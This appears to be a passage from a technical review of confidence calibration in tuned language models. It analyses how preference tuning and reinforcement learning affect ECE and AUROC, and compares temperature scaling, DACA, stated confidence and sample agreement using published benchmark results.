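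GSM8K accounts for nearly all of DPO's average loss in AUROC. Over the other six tasks, the mean changed by less than 0.001, although BoolQ lost 0.056 and HellaSwag gained 0.041. It is therefore too broad to say that DPO damages ranking. GRPO's average gain of 0.003 also combines uneven results, including a loss of 0.050 on AG News and a gain of 0.040 on TriviaQA.

On GSM8K before DPO, accuracy rose almost steadily from 75.6% in the lowest of the ten confidence groups to 98.6% in the highest. After DPO, it was 82.4% in the lowest group and between 93% and 98% in the other nine, with no clear trend among them. The score could still pick out the least accurate tenth but did little to rank the rest. In the normal-distribution illustration above, a fall in AUROC this large would require adding unrelated variation with about four times the variance that the sharpened scores already had within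 each class.

Ties are another possible cause, since nine groups again have a mean confidence that rounds to 1.000, and tied answers would be placed in them in arbitrary order. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the published averages. Sampling error is a less likely explanation. The test set has about 1,300 questions, so the two AUROCs are based on roughly 100 and 80 wrong answers, but a drop of 0.144 in AUROC is large even with so few.

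The choice of training pairs doesn't seem to fully explain the drops in AUROC. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected answer in the DPO data was an empty string, so these pairs taught the model to prefer answering over not answering, but not to prefer right solutions over wrong ones. However, the self-evaluation pairs did contrast "Yes" with "No", and AUROC rose on plain TriviaQA, which used the same empty strings.

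Xie and colleagues explain the improvement in ECE by higher accuracy. Most confidences are close to 1, so ECE falls as accuracy rises, and average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.6% with GRPO and 81.3% with DPO. This accounts for most of the change. TriviaQA is an exception, because its accuracy hardly moved while ECE fell by a quarter to a third. Confidence on that task jumps from about 0 to about 1, and in the starting model the jump came too early. The fourth-lowest group had a mean confidence of 0.977 but was right 34% of the time. After GRPO, the jump came between a group that was right 44% of the time and one that was right 67% of the time. This looks like a constant shift toward "No" with $a$ undiminished, which an order-preserving map could have achieved without any training.

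Two features of the design limit what the experiment says about preference tuning. Qwen3 had already gone through GRPO as its last training step, so the starting column is not a base model and the comparison shows only the effect of further tuning. The "preferences" were correctness labels, with no human judge and no reward for style, which removes the most obvious source of a question-dependent shift. (Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, by contrast, improved both measures.)

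Sharpening looks less inevitable in Xie and colleagues' broader comparison than in their theory. They describe it as consistent across the five open models they tested and note that nearly all modern models end their training with reinforcement learning. But GLM-4-9B had an ECE of 0.016 to 0.037 on three of the four classification tasks, with AUROCs around 0.83. Either its tuning was gentler or its developers did something that preserved the scale of its confidence.

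### Confidence before and after reasoning

Reinforcement learning can change the ranking much more than this, and in both directions within one model. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned from a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning). The second used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies a target distribution for every token. None of this is preference tuning, because the reward comes from checking the answer, but the optimizer is the same kind.

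Their confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is. With $V_k$ the $k$ most likely next tokens after the text $s$,

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k} \log p(v \mid s)$$

A peaked distribution leaves little probability for the other candidates, which makes the average larger. Li and colleagues computed this score once before the model started reasoning and tested whether it ranked the problems the model would solve above those it would not. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of its sampled answers was right. They also averaged the score over every token of each finished solution, kept the most confident 10% of the solutions to each problem and took a vote among them. The table gives averages over four benchmarks of competition mathematics.

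| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the score before reasoning ranked problems backwards. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, and on MATH500, the largest, it was 0.255, against 0.613 for the starting model. Two of the others have only 30 problems each, so their figures are unreliable, but the MATH500 result is enough to show the reversal. The score still carried information after training, since reversing it would turn an AUROC of 0.320 into 0.680, which is above 0.644 and would be the best in the column. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's early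 confidence becomes a poor guide to difficulty because outcome rewards give no token-by-token guidance. A score based on the first token may also mostly reflect how fixed the model's opening phrase is. They did not test either explanation.

The reinforcement-learning model's confidence was the most useful once solutions were complete. Voting among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, and from 29.3% to 40.7% on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the supervised and distilled versions. On the 2024 problems, the reinforcement-learning model began with nearly the same confidence in its right and wrong solutions, and the two separated as the solutions went on. The distilled model began with less confidence in its wrong solutions than in its right ones but ended with more.

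These two results need not conflict. Ranking problems before reasoning compares scores across questions, so any shift $b(q)$ between questions affects the ranking. Choosing among finished solutions to one problem compares scores within a question, where $b(q)$ is the same for every candidate and cancels. A model with a large question-dependent shift can therefore be bad at the first task and good at the second. The results may also differ because the score is read at different places in the two tests. Li and colleagues report voting accuracy but no AUROC for finished solutions, so their figures don't show how well the score would rank solutions to different problems in a single review queue.

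## What rescaling repairs in tuned models

Fitting a single temperature to a tuned model on some graded answers takes seconds and shows how much of the model's miscalibration is due to scale. In the tests below, it removes most of the calibration error but doesn't change how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

### Fitting one temperature

The team needs questions that resemble the ones the model will face and whose right answers it knows. It records the logit $z_{i,k}$ of every option $k$ on question $i$, sets part of the data aside, and uses the rest to find the temperature that minimizes the log-loss (another name for cross-entropy), where $y_i$ is the right option:

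$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

The loss is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fit achieves:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k p_{i,k}(T)\,z_{i,k}$$

At the fitted temperature, the average logit of the correct options equals the average that the rescaled probabilities predict. Average confidence can still differ from accuracy, because a single parameter generally cannot satisfy both conditions. The team then computes ECE on held-out data, with and without the temperature, and uses a second random split to check whether $T$ depends much on which answers were in the fitting half.

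Choosing $T$ to minimize ECE is riskier than minimizing log-loss. As $T$ grows, every confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ options, and this constant score has a low ECE if the model's accuracy is close to $1/K$. Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, so it does not reward a constant score just for matching the model's accuracy.

### Turning stated confidences back into logits

A stated confidence comes without logits, but one can treat it as the probability of "right" in a two-way choice between right and wrong. Its log-odds then take the place of the logit:

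$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped function. For the ten answers from the first section, the log-loss is lowest at $T \approx 3.9$. The confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.77 and the one of 0.70 becomes 0.55. The Brier score improves from 0.294 to 0.224, a little short of the 0.213 that Platt scaling reached, and AUROC stays at 0.708.

Platt scaling does better because it also fits a constant. A temperature leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 and can't move other scores across it, so the ten answers still have an average confidence of 0.65 against an accuracy of 0.60. On a task where a model states 0.9 and is right 30% of the time, a temperature can at best lower its confidence to 0.5.

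No temperature can lower a stated confidence of exactly 1, because its log-odds are infinite. Software has to cap the score just below 1 before rescaling, and the choice of cap affects the fitted $T$.

### Six models as content moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination on the same answers. Its benchmark combines seven safety datasets into one task, deciding whether to flag content as unsafe. About half of its roughly 1,400 items are harmful and the rest are benign. Hu tested six open instruction-tuned models and defined confidence as the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of both options. For each of 20 random splits, Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half.

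The next table adds the error rates when the model handles every item and when it handles only the half it is most confident about. The last column is E-AURC, calculated here by subtracting the area for a perfect ranking from Hu's risk-coverage areas.

| Model | Fitted $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 0.04 |
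| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% | 0.17 |

Rescaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. $T$ varied little between splits, except for Llama, where its standard deviation was 1.2. The last three columns are the same before and after scaling. Hu infers this from the invariance proof, which applies exactly here because there are only two options.

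After scaling, OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B are almost equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.048 and 0.051. But if a reviewer handles the half of the items on which each model is least confident, OLMo still gets about a quarter of the remaining items wrong, compared with about a twelfth for Qwen2.5-7B. OLMo's lower accuracy explains only part of this gap, since it also has the highest E-AURC of the six models. Before scaling, OLMo tied with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen for the lowest ECE, so a team choosing by ECE might have picked the model whose confidence is worst at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

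Llama's remaining error of 0.118 has another cause. The model flags nearly everything, including 85% of the benign items, and changing the temperature doesn't change any verdict. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Llama is right on 53.6% of items, so giving every verdict a confidence of 0.5 would produce an ECE of 0.036, lower than with the fitted temperature. Part of the problem may be a constant preference for the letter A, which stood for "flag". When Hu swapped the letters on one dataset, the share of benign items that Llama flagged fell from 97% to 33%. A correction with a fitted constant could remove such a preference, but it would also change some verdicts.

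Hu also compared the token probability with a stated confidence from 1 to 10 and with the agreement among five sampled answers. AURC in the next table is the area under the risk-coverage curve, so lower is better.

| Model | ECE, stated number | ECE, token probability after scaling | AURC, token probability | AURC, stated number | AURC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
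| Gemma-2-9B | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.166 | 0.035 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.189 | 0.118 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Without scaling, the stated number was better calibrated than the token probability for all six models. After scaling, the token probability had both the lower ECE and the better ranking for five of the six, so a team using one of those five does not have to choose between calibration and ranking. This comparison is a little unfair to the stated numbers, which Hu did not rescale. Agreement gave the worst ranking for five models. Ties are a likely reason, since five samples of a two-way answer can produce only a few different scores.

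All six models in the benchmark had already been through post-training. A $T$ of 9.0 therefore shows how overconfident the tuned Llama is on this task, but not how much of that overconfidence came from tuning.

### A temperature of 47.9

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, used temperature scaling as a baseline for stated confidences. The model was Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, which is not preference tuning. They tested the model on MedQA, four-option questions from medical licensing exams, and looked for a confidence cutoff above which at least 75% of answers were right.

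The best temperature was about 47.9. It compressed the model's stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62, but the risk-coverage curve did not change. At the highest cutoff (1.0 before scaling, 0.62 after), accuracy on the validation questions was 66.6% both times, and no cutoff reached 75% accuracy.

A low ECE would be little evidence that a score like this separates right answers from wrong ones. The models in the comparison were right on 57% to 59% of the questions, so any score confined to 0.50–0.62 has an average within nine points of the accuracy, even if it ranks the answers at random. Scaling still helps a user who accepts only answers scored above 0.75. Before scaling, that user would have accepted the answers with a stated confidence of 1.0, about a third of which were wrong. After scaling, the user accepts none, which is the right decision for a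 model that can't meet the target.

Much of the size of $T$ probably comes from the cap, though Luo, Wu and colleagues read the high value as a sign of severe overconfidence. A top score of 0.62 at $T = 47.9$ implies that a stated 1.0 had log-odds of about 23, so the cap was roughly $10^{-10}$ below 1. With a cap of 0.999, a $T$ of about 14 would have mapped a stated 1.0 to the same 0.62. Temperatures for stated confidences are therefore hard to compare with those for token probabilities, such as Hu's.

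### Setting the temperature without labels

Graded answers can be expensive, especially in medicine or mathematics. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model instead, on the grounds that it is usually much better calibrated than its tuned version. The obvious approach is to run both models on ungraded questions and choose the $T$ that minimizes the KL divergence between the tuned model's probabilities and the base model's.

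This makes the tuned model underconfident. If a calibrated base model is right on 60% of questions, its average confidence is 0.60. A tuned model that is right on 70% but has the same average confidence is underconfident by ten points. The problem comes from questions on which the two models choose different options, because the base model's probabilities there describe its own answer. These questions also push $T$ upward, since flattening the tuned model's distribution is the easiest way to bring it closer to that of a model that prefers another option.

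The best temperature for a question is infinite only if the average of the tuned logits, weighted by the base probabilities, is no higher than their plain average. The paper states a different condition as a proposition, that the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below $1/k$, with $k$ options. That condition is enough with two options but not in general. For example, with tuned logits of (2, 1.9, 0, 0) and base probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.05, 0.05), the tuned model's choice has a base probability below 1/4, but the best temperature is about 0.95. The practical worry remains, because the fitted temperature did climb to very high values when Luo, Wang and colleagues trained it on disagreements alone.

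Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) fits $T$ only on questions where the base and tuned models choose the same option. On MMLU, with one temperature per subject, it lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086 and that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 0.129 to 0.078. Ordinary temperature scaling with labels reached 0.097 and 0.084. Each subject had only a small graded validation set, and a temperature fitted on few answers is unreliable, so these results don't show that labels are a worse calibration target than a base model's confidence.

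The base model does not have to be related to the tuned one. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so the experiment used three small open base models to calibrate it on MedMCQA, another medical benchmark. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and it was lower when the base model was better calibrated. DACA also works on open-ended questions with self-evaluation confidence, where the two options are "Yes" and "No". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, it cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052.

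The most informative test for preference tuning used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released after successive stages of post-training. The figures are for MedMCQA.

| Post-training so far | ECE before | ECE after DACA | Brier score before | Brier score after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
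| The same, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised ECE by ten points and the Brier score by 0.045. A single temperature, fitted without labels, removed nearly all of the difference. If DPO had also made the ranking clearly worse, the Brier score after scaling should have stayed above that of the first version, because rescaling hardly changes the refinement term. It didn't, so the damage here seems to be almost entirely sharpening. A gain in accuracy could still have hidden some loss of ranking, but we can't check this because the table has neither accuracies nor AUROCs. The scaled scores are also only moderately informative in all three versions, since a constant 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25.

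DACA inherits any errors in the base model's confidence. It also assumes that a temperature fitted on questions where the base and tuned models agree also works where they disagree. The questions they agree on are probably easier, so the base model may be underconfident on them, while the tuned model may still be overconfident on the rest. These two errors would partly cancel in an overall ECE.

### What a usable scale buys

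The same paper reports that DACA improves selective classification, in which the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. On MedMCQA, accuracy on the accepted answers was higher after scaling at every threshold tested. But scaling lowers confidence, so the same threshold accepts fewer answers, and usually better ones. Raising the threshold on the raw score would have had nearly the same effect, because temperature scaling with four options changes the order of only a few answers. A fair test of ranking compares accuracy when the raw and scaled scores accept the same number of answers.

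An experiment by Xie and colleagues allows this comparison. Their system answers a TriviaQA question from memory and computes its self-evaluation confidence. If that is below a threshold, it retrieves documents, answers again and keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence. They ran it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and with the version after supervised fine-tuning, whose AUROC on these questions was 0.908 against 0.829. The last column shows each accuracy gain as a share of the same model's gain when it retrieves every time.

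| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.86 | 44% |
| | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.09 | 51% |
| | 0.70 | 29.0% | 10.24 | 58% |
| | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.62 | 60% |
| | always | 100% | 17.77 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.76 | 4% |
| | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.31 | 42% |
| | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.75 | 95% |
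| | 0.90 | 83.5% | 19.66 | almost 100% |
| | always | 100% | 19.75 | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the instruct model's retrieval rate only from 25% to 31%, but increases the fine-tuned model's from 1.6% to 83.5%. More than a fifth of the instruct model's scores are below 0.01, over two thirds are at least 0.9, and only 9% lie in between.

Rescaling could close almost all of that difference in control. An order-preserving map can move the cutoff for any retrieval rate to 0.7 or another convenient value. A single temperature would not be enough, because it cannot move scores across 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the instruct model would still retrieve for 25% to 29% of the questions, although it gets 46% of all the questions wrong. Platt scaling or isotonic regression could correct this. A team that only wants to retrieve for 58% of the questions can skip the map and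 choose the right cutoff among the scores above 0.9. Scores of exactly 1 are the one obstacle, because no cutoff separates them.

The gain at a given retrieval rate depends on the ranking, which rescaling cannot change. At rates near 20%, the fine-tuned model gained 8.31 points from retrieving for 19.4% of the questions, and the instruct model gained 7.86 points from 21.5%. Extrapolating the instruct model's figures to 19.4% gives about 7.1 points, so the fine-tuned model leads by roughly 1.2. More than half of this lead arises because the fine-tuned model benefits more from documents in general, having been slightly less accurate without them (52.5% against 54.2%). As a share of the maximum gain, its lead at 19.4% is only two percentage points, about 42% against 40%.

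Xie and colleagues go too far when they attribute the whole difference in efficiency to better calibration. Most of it comes from a threshold that doesn't work, which a few hundred graded answers would fix. The advantage from ranking may be larger at retrieval rates between 31% and 100%, where the instruct model was not measured. Xie and colleagues also did not test a rescaled instruct model, so these estimates rest on the published points alone.

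### When a fitted temperature stops working

A temperature fitted on one mix of questions can be wrong for another. Half the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, but on most platforms harmful posts are rare. If 5% of the content were harmful and each model kept its rates of false alarms and misses, Gemma's accuracy would fall from 83% to 74%, because it often flags benign content. OLMo's would rise from 68% to 88%, because most of its mistakes are failures to flag harmful content. A temperature fitted on the balanced items would then leave Gemma overconfident and OLMo underconfident, even though both looked well calibrated in testing.

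Rewording the prompt can also change a model's answers enough that a team would have to fit its temperature again. When Hu reworded the instructions without changing the order of the options, the share of benign items that Llama flagged on one dataset fell from 97% to 49%.

Errors that differ by topic are harder to notice, because an overall ECE averages over them. OLMo was right on about half of the items from BeaverTails (questions paired with possibly harmful replies) and on 69% of those from Aegis (prompts and conversations labeled by type of harm). Its ECEs on the two, 0.446 and 0.039, imply average confidences of roughly 0.94 and about 0.7, so the model was more confident where it was less accurate. Its fitted temperature of 2.7 lowers a confidence of 0.94 to 0.73, which is still too high for BeaverTails, and one of 0.70 to 0.58, which is now too low for Aegis. Yet the pooled ECE after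 scaling was only 0.048.

As in the earlier example with two topics, this also harms the ranking. When Hu kept the most confident half of each dataset instead of the most confident half overall, OLMo's error rate fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. The same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's error rate slightly, from 8.4% to 9.7%, so treating topics separately only helps when confidence is not comparable between them. A separate temperature for each topic can correct the mismatch, but it requires graded answers for every topic.

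Researchers sometimes reuse a temperature on new tasks without checking it there. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, fitted $T = 3.3$ for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, minimizing ECE rather than log-loss. At that temperature the ECE was 0.09 and the AUROC 0.88. They then used 3.3 in all their other experiments, including four-option trivia and mathematics questions. They had designed the latitude questions so that the model would get about 75% right, but it got 40.5% right on the trivia. That temperature would still suit the trivia only if the model's logits shrank along with its accuracy, and the latitude results don't show whether they did.

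Kadavath and colleagues fitted a single temperature of 2.5 that worked on three evaluations, so a temperature can transfer between tasks. Hu's six temperatures range from 2.7 to 9.0 on identical items, which means the right value for one model does not indicate the right value for another. Even with the same model, a team that moves to a new task should grade a sample of the model's answers on that task before relying on the old temperature.

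## Better confidence signals from an unchanged model

If a confidence score still ranks answers badly after rescaling, a team can look for more evidence about the same answers before considering further training. It can compare an answer's probability with those of the alternatives, ask the model a follow-up question, draw more samples, read the model's internal state, or query the base model. Each method can improve the ranking because it uses information that the original score leaves out.

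### How much a second signal can add

If $S$ is all the signals a team has about an answer and $\eta(S)$ is the probability that an answer with those signals is right, no ranking based on $S$ can beat sorting by $\eta(S)$. When the team keeps a fixed share of the answers, their expected accuracy is their average $\eta$, which is highest when the team keeps the answers with the largest $\eta$. This also keeps the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones, so sorting by $\eta(S)$ gives the highest ROC curve.

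Adding a second signal can't worsen the best possible ranking, because a team can always ignore it. Recalibrating one signal can't produce a better ranking than ranking by $\eta$ for that signal alone, and an increasing map can't even exceed the convex hull of the signal's ROC curve.

The size of the gain depends on how much the signals overlap. Suppose two signals have AUROCs of $A_1$ and $A_2$, both are normally distributed with equal spreads among right and wrong answers, and their correlation within each group is $r$. With $a = \Phi^{-1}(A_1)$ and $b = \Phi^{-1}(A_2)$, the best combination has

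$$AUROC = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2rab}{1 - r^2}}\right)$$

Two signals with an AUROC of 0.75 each reach 0.830 together if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.756 if $r = 0.9$. A signal that is useless alone can also help. If the second signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and $r = 0.6$, the combination reaches 0.80, because the second signal measures part of the noise in the first. The question's topic helps in this way when the model's confidence shifts with the topic.

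These figures are ceilings. A combination fitted on few graded answers can rank worse than its best ingredient.

| Signal | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized token probability | one division | probabilities of the allowed answers |
| Self-evaluation confidence | one short prompt and one output token | probabilities of "Yes" and "No" |
| Stated confidence | a few output tokens | text only |
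| Agreement between samples | one full answer per extra sample | text only |
| Classifier on hidden states | a small calculation, after training on graded answers | the model's internal states |
| Base model's probability | one pass of the answer through the base model | the base model's weights |

### Normalizing over the allowed answers

When a question has a fixed list of possible answers, the raw probability of the chosen label depends both on how strongly the model prefers that label to the others and on how likely it is to begin its response with any label. Normalizing removes the second factor by dividing the chosen label's probability by the total for all allowed labels. Suppose a model gives its chosen label 0.50, the other labels a total of 0.02 and unrelated tokens 0.48. On another question it gives the chosen label 0.60, the others 0.35 and unrelated tokens 0.05. The raw score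 ranks the second answer higher, but the normalized scores are 0.96 and 0.63, which reverses the order. Normalizing can reorder answers this way because it uses the other labels' probabilities, which a function of the raw score alone cannot do.

Xie and colleagues compared the AUROC of both scores for five tuned models. The table shows their average results separately for the four classification tasks and the three tasks where the model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No".

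| Model | Classification, raw | Classification, normalized | Self-evaluation, raw | Self-evaluation, normalized | All seven, raw | All seven, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.510 | 0.740 | 0.574 | 0.760 | 0.538 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.654 | 0.786 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.795 | 0.774 | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.806 |
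| Qwen3-30B | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.821 | 0.827 | 0.799 | 0.810 |

(Xie and colleagues print 0.771 as the normalized average for Gemma-3-12B, but its seven results average 0.786.)

Gemma-3-4B's raw score was nearly useless, and on BoolQ (0.457) and AG News (0.427) it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Dividing the same probabilities by their total over the allowed labels raised these figures to 0.788 and 0.718. GLM-4-9B gained almost nothing, probably because it already puts nearly all its probability on the allowed labels. A team that measured only the raw score could therefore wrongly conclude that tuning had destroyed Gemma's ability to rank its answers.

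Normalizing lowered AUROC in five of the 35 comparisons, by at most 0.018 (Qwen3-30B on BoolQ), so Xie and colleagues' description of the improvement as consistent across all models and tasks is slightly too strong. A small loss is possible because the probability on unrelated tokens can help predict whether the answer is right, and normalizing discards that probability.

### Asking the model about its answer

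Normalizing requires a list of possible answers, which open questions don't have. Self-evaluation solves this by turning any question into a choice between "Yes" and "No". Across the five models, its normalized AUROC was 0.686 to 0.801 on GSM8K and 0.748 to 0.859 on TriviaQA without documents. Xie and colleagues used no worked examples in the prompt, although Kadavath and colleagues had relied on them.

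Stated confidence requires only the model's text output, so it also works with models whose providers hide token probabilities. Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. Each model reasoned at length before giving an answer and a stated confidence. With a single sample, the stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in other sciences and 0.685 in the humanities.

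Changing how the model was asked for its confidence made little difference. In a comparison of six methods, the model gave a confidence number along with its answer in three, and in the other three it read its finished reasoning in a second pass and rated it. The methods' average AUROCs ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 in mathematics and from 0.680 to 0.718 in the humanities, and neither approach was consistently better. The second pass also requires another run of a reasoning model.

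### Agreement between samples

To measure agreement between free-form answers, researchers first have a second model group the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy uses the same groups. With $n_c$ of $N$ samples in group $c$, it is

$$H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\log\frac{n_c}{N}$$

and its negative can serve as a confidence score. Both scores are at their maximum confidence when every sample falls in one group.

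Sharpening from preference tuning makes that happen more often. The discussion of training objectives used three kinds of two-way question, on which answer A is right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. The next table shows how often eight samples would all agree, using the model's probabilities from that example.

| Share of questions on which A is right | Calibrated model | After reward with a KL penalty | After DPO |
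|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 50% | 92% |
| 70% | 6% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 43% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |

After DPO, almost every answer gets the maximum agreement score. The token probabilities still order the three groups correctly, but eight samples are too few to tell a probability of 0.989 from one of 0.9999. Sharpening can therefore ruin an agreement score even when precisely recorded token probabilities keep the correct order.

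The measurements of Del and colleagues include a case that looks like this. On GSM8K, the agreement score of Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of 0.570 with two samples, 0.586 with five and 0.597 with eight. With two samples the score has only two values, so if a share $r$ of the right answers and a share $w$ of the wrong ones came out the same both times,

$$AUROC = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - w}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.570 means that right answers repeated only 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The other two models reached about 0.76 with eight samples on the same problems. Sampling temperature alone doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3's temperature of 0.6 makes samples more alike, but DeepSeek-R1-8B used the same temperature. Qwen3 probably makes few mistakes on these easy problems and repeats the ones it makes, and more samples can't expose a mistake that it repeats every time.

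Agreement is still useful alongside other signals. Del and colleagues added it to the stated confidence with equal weights. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Sum, 2 samples | Sum, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
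| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

With two samples, the sum of the two signals ranked answers better than either signal alone did with eight. Using fewer samples saves compute because each one is a full chain of reasoning, up to 60,000 tokens long. The mathematics average slightly overstates the gain, since a third of that average comes from 60 AIME problems whose results vary widely. On the other two mathematics tasks, going from one stated confidence to the two-sample sum raised AUROC by 0.07 and 0.09.

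The two signals appear to overlap little, judging by the formula for two signals. From their separate AUROCs with two samples, it predicts that uncorrelated signals would have combined AUROCs of 0.796, 0.794 and 0.737 in the three groups of tasks, and the sums did slightly better in all three. The formula is only a rough guide here, because agreement with two samples is far from normally distributed. Del and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between the signals was lowest in mathematics, which fits the larger gain there, and rose with more samples, which fits the diminishing returns.

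Any weighted mixture of stated confidence and agreement gave nearly the same AUROC, which dropped only when one signal had no weight. Ties probably explain this, since stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers and agreement has few possible values. Even a small weight on one signal is enough to break the other's ties.

### Hedging, token probability and agreement compared

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared three confidence signals on five tuned models from different developers, the largest being Gemma-4-31B. They drew 20 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The hedging score is how confident one answer from the largest group sounds, as rated by three of the five models. The token score is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, averaged over that group. The agreement score is the share of the 20 answers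 that fall in that group. They call it semantic uncertainty, although it isn't an entropy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC, hedging | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.719 | 0.538 | 0.609 | 0.652 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 0.564 | 0.497 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.493 | 0.616 | 0.624 | 0.642 |

Agreement was best or tied for best on all three, but its lead over token probability is smaller than the variation between models (standard deviations up to 0.08). All three signals are weak. For many questions, all 20 answers fell into a single group, so a large share of the agreement scores were tied at 1.

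The hedging results contradict those of Tao and colleagues, who found that hedging beat both the token probability and the stated number by roughly 10% on average over 80 models. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Tao and colleagues asked for a short analysis and invited hedges, while the main MMLU prompt in the later comparison asked for only the answer letter, which leaves no wording to judge. The judging models in the later comparison were also instructed to rate short, decisive answers as confident. Yet asking the five models to hedge raised the AUROC of the hedging score only from 0.513 to 0.565 on MMLU and from 0.498 to 0.521 on SQuAD 2.0. The formatting artifact among the smallest models in the earlier study may also explain some of the difference.

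### Classifiers on hidden states

At every layer, a language model represents each token in its context as a vector called the hidden state, which typically contains several thousand numbers. The output layer computes the logits, which determine the next-token probabilities, from the final layer's hidden state for the last token. The best ranking that can be computed from that hidden state is therefore at least as good as the best one from the probabilities.

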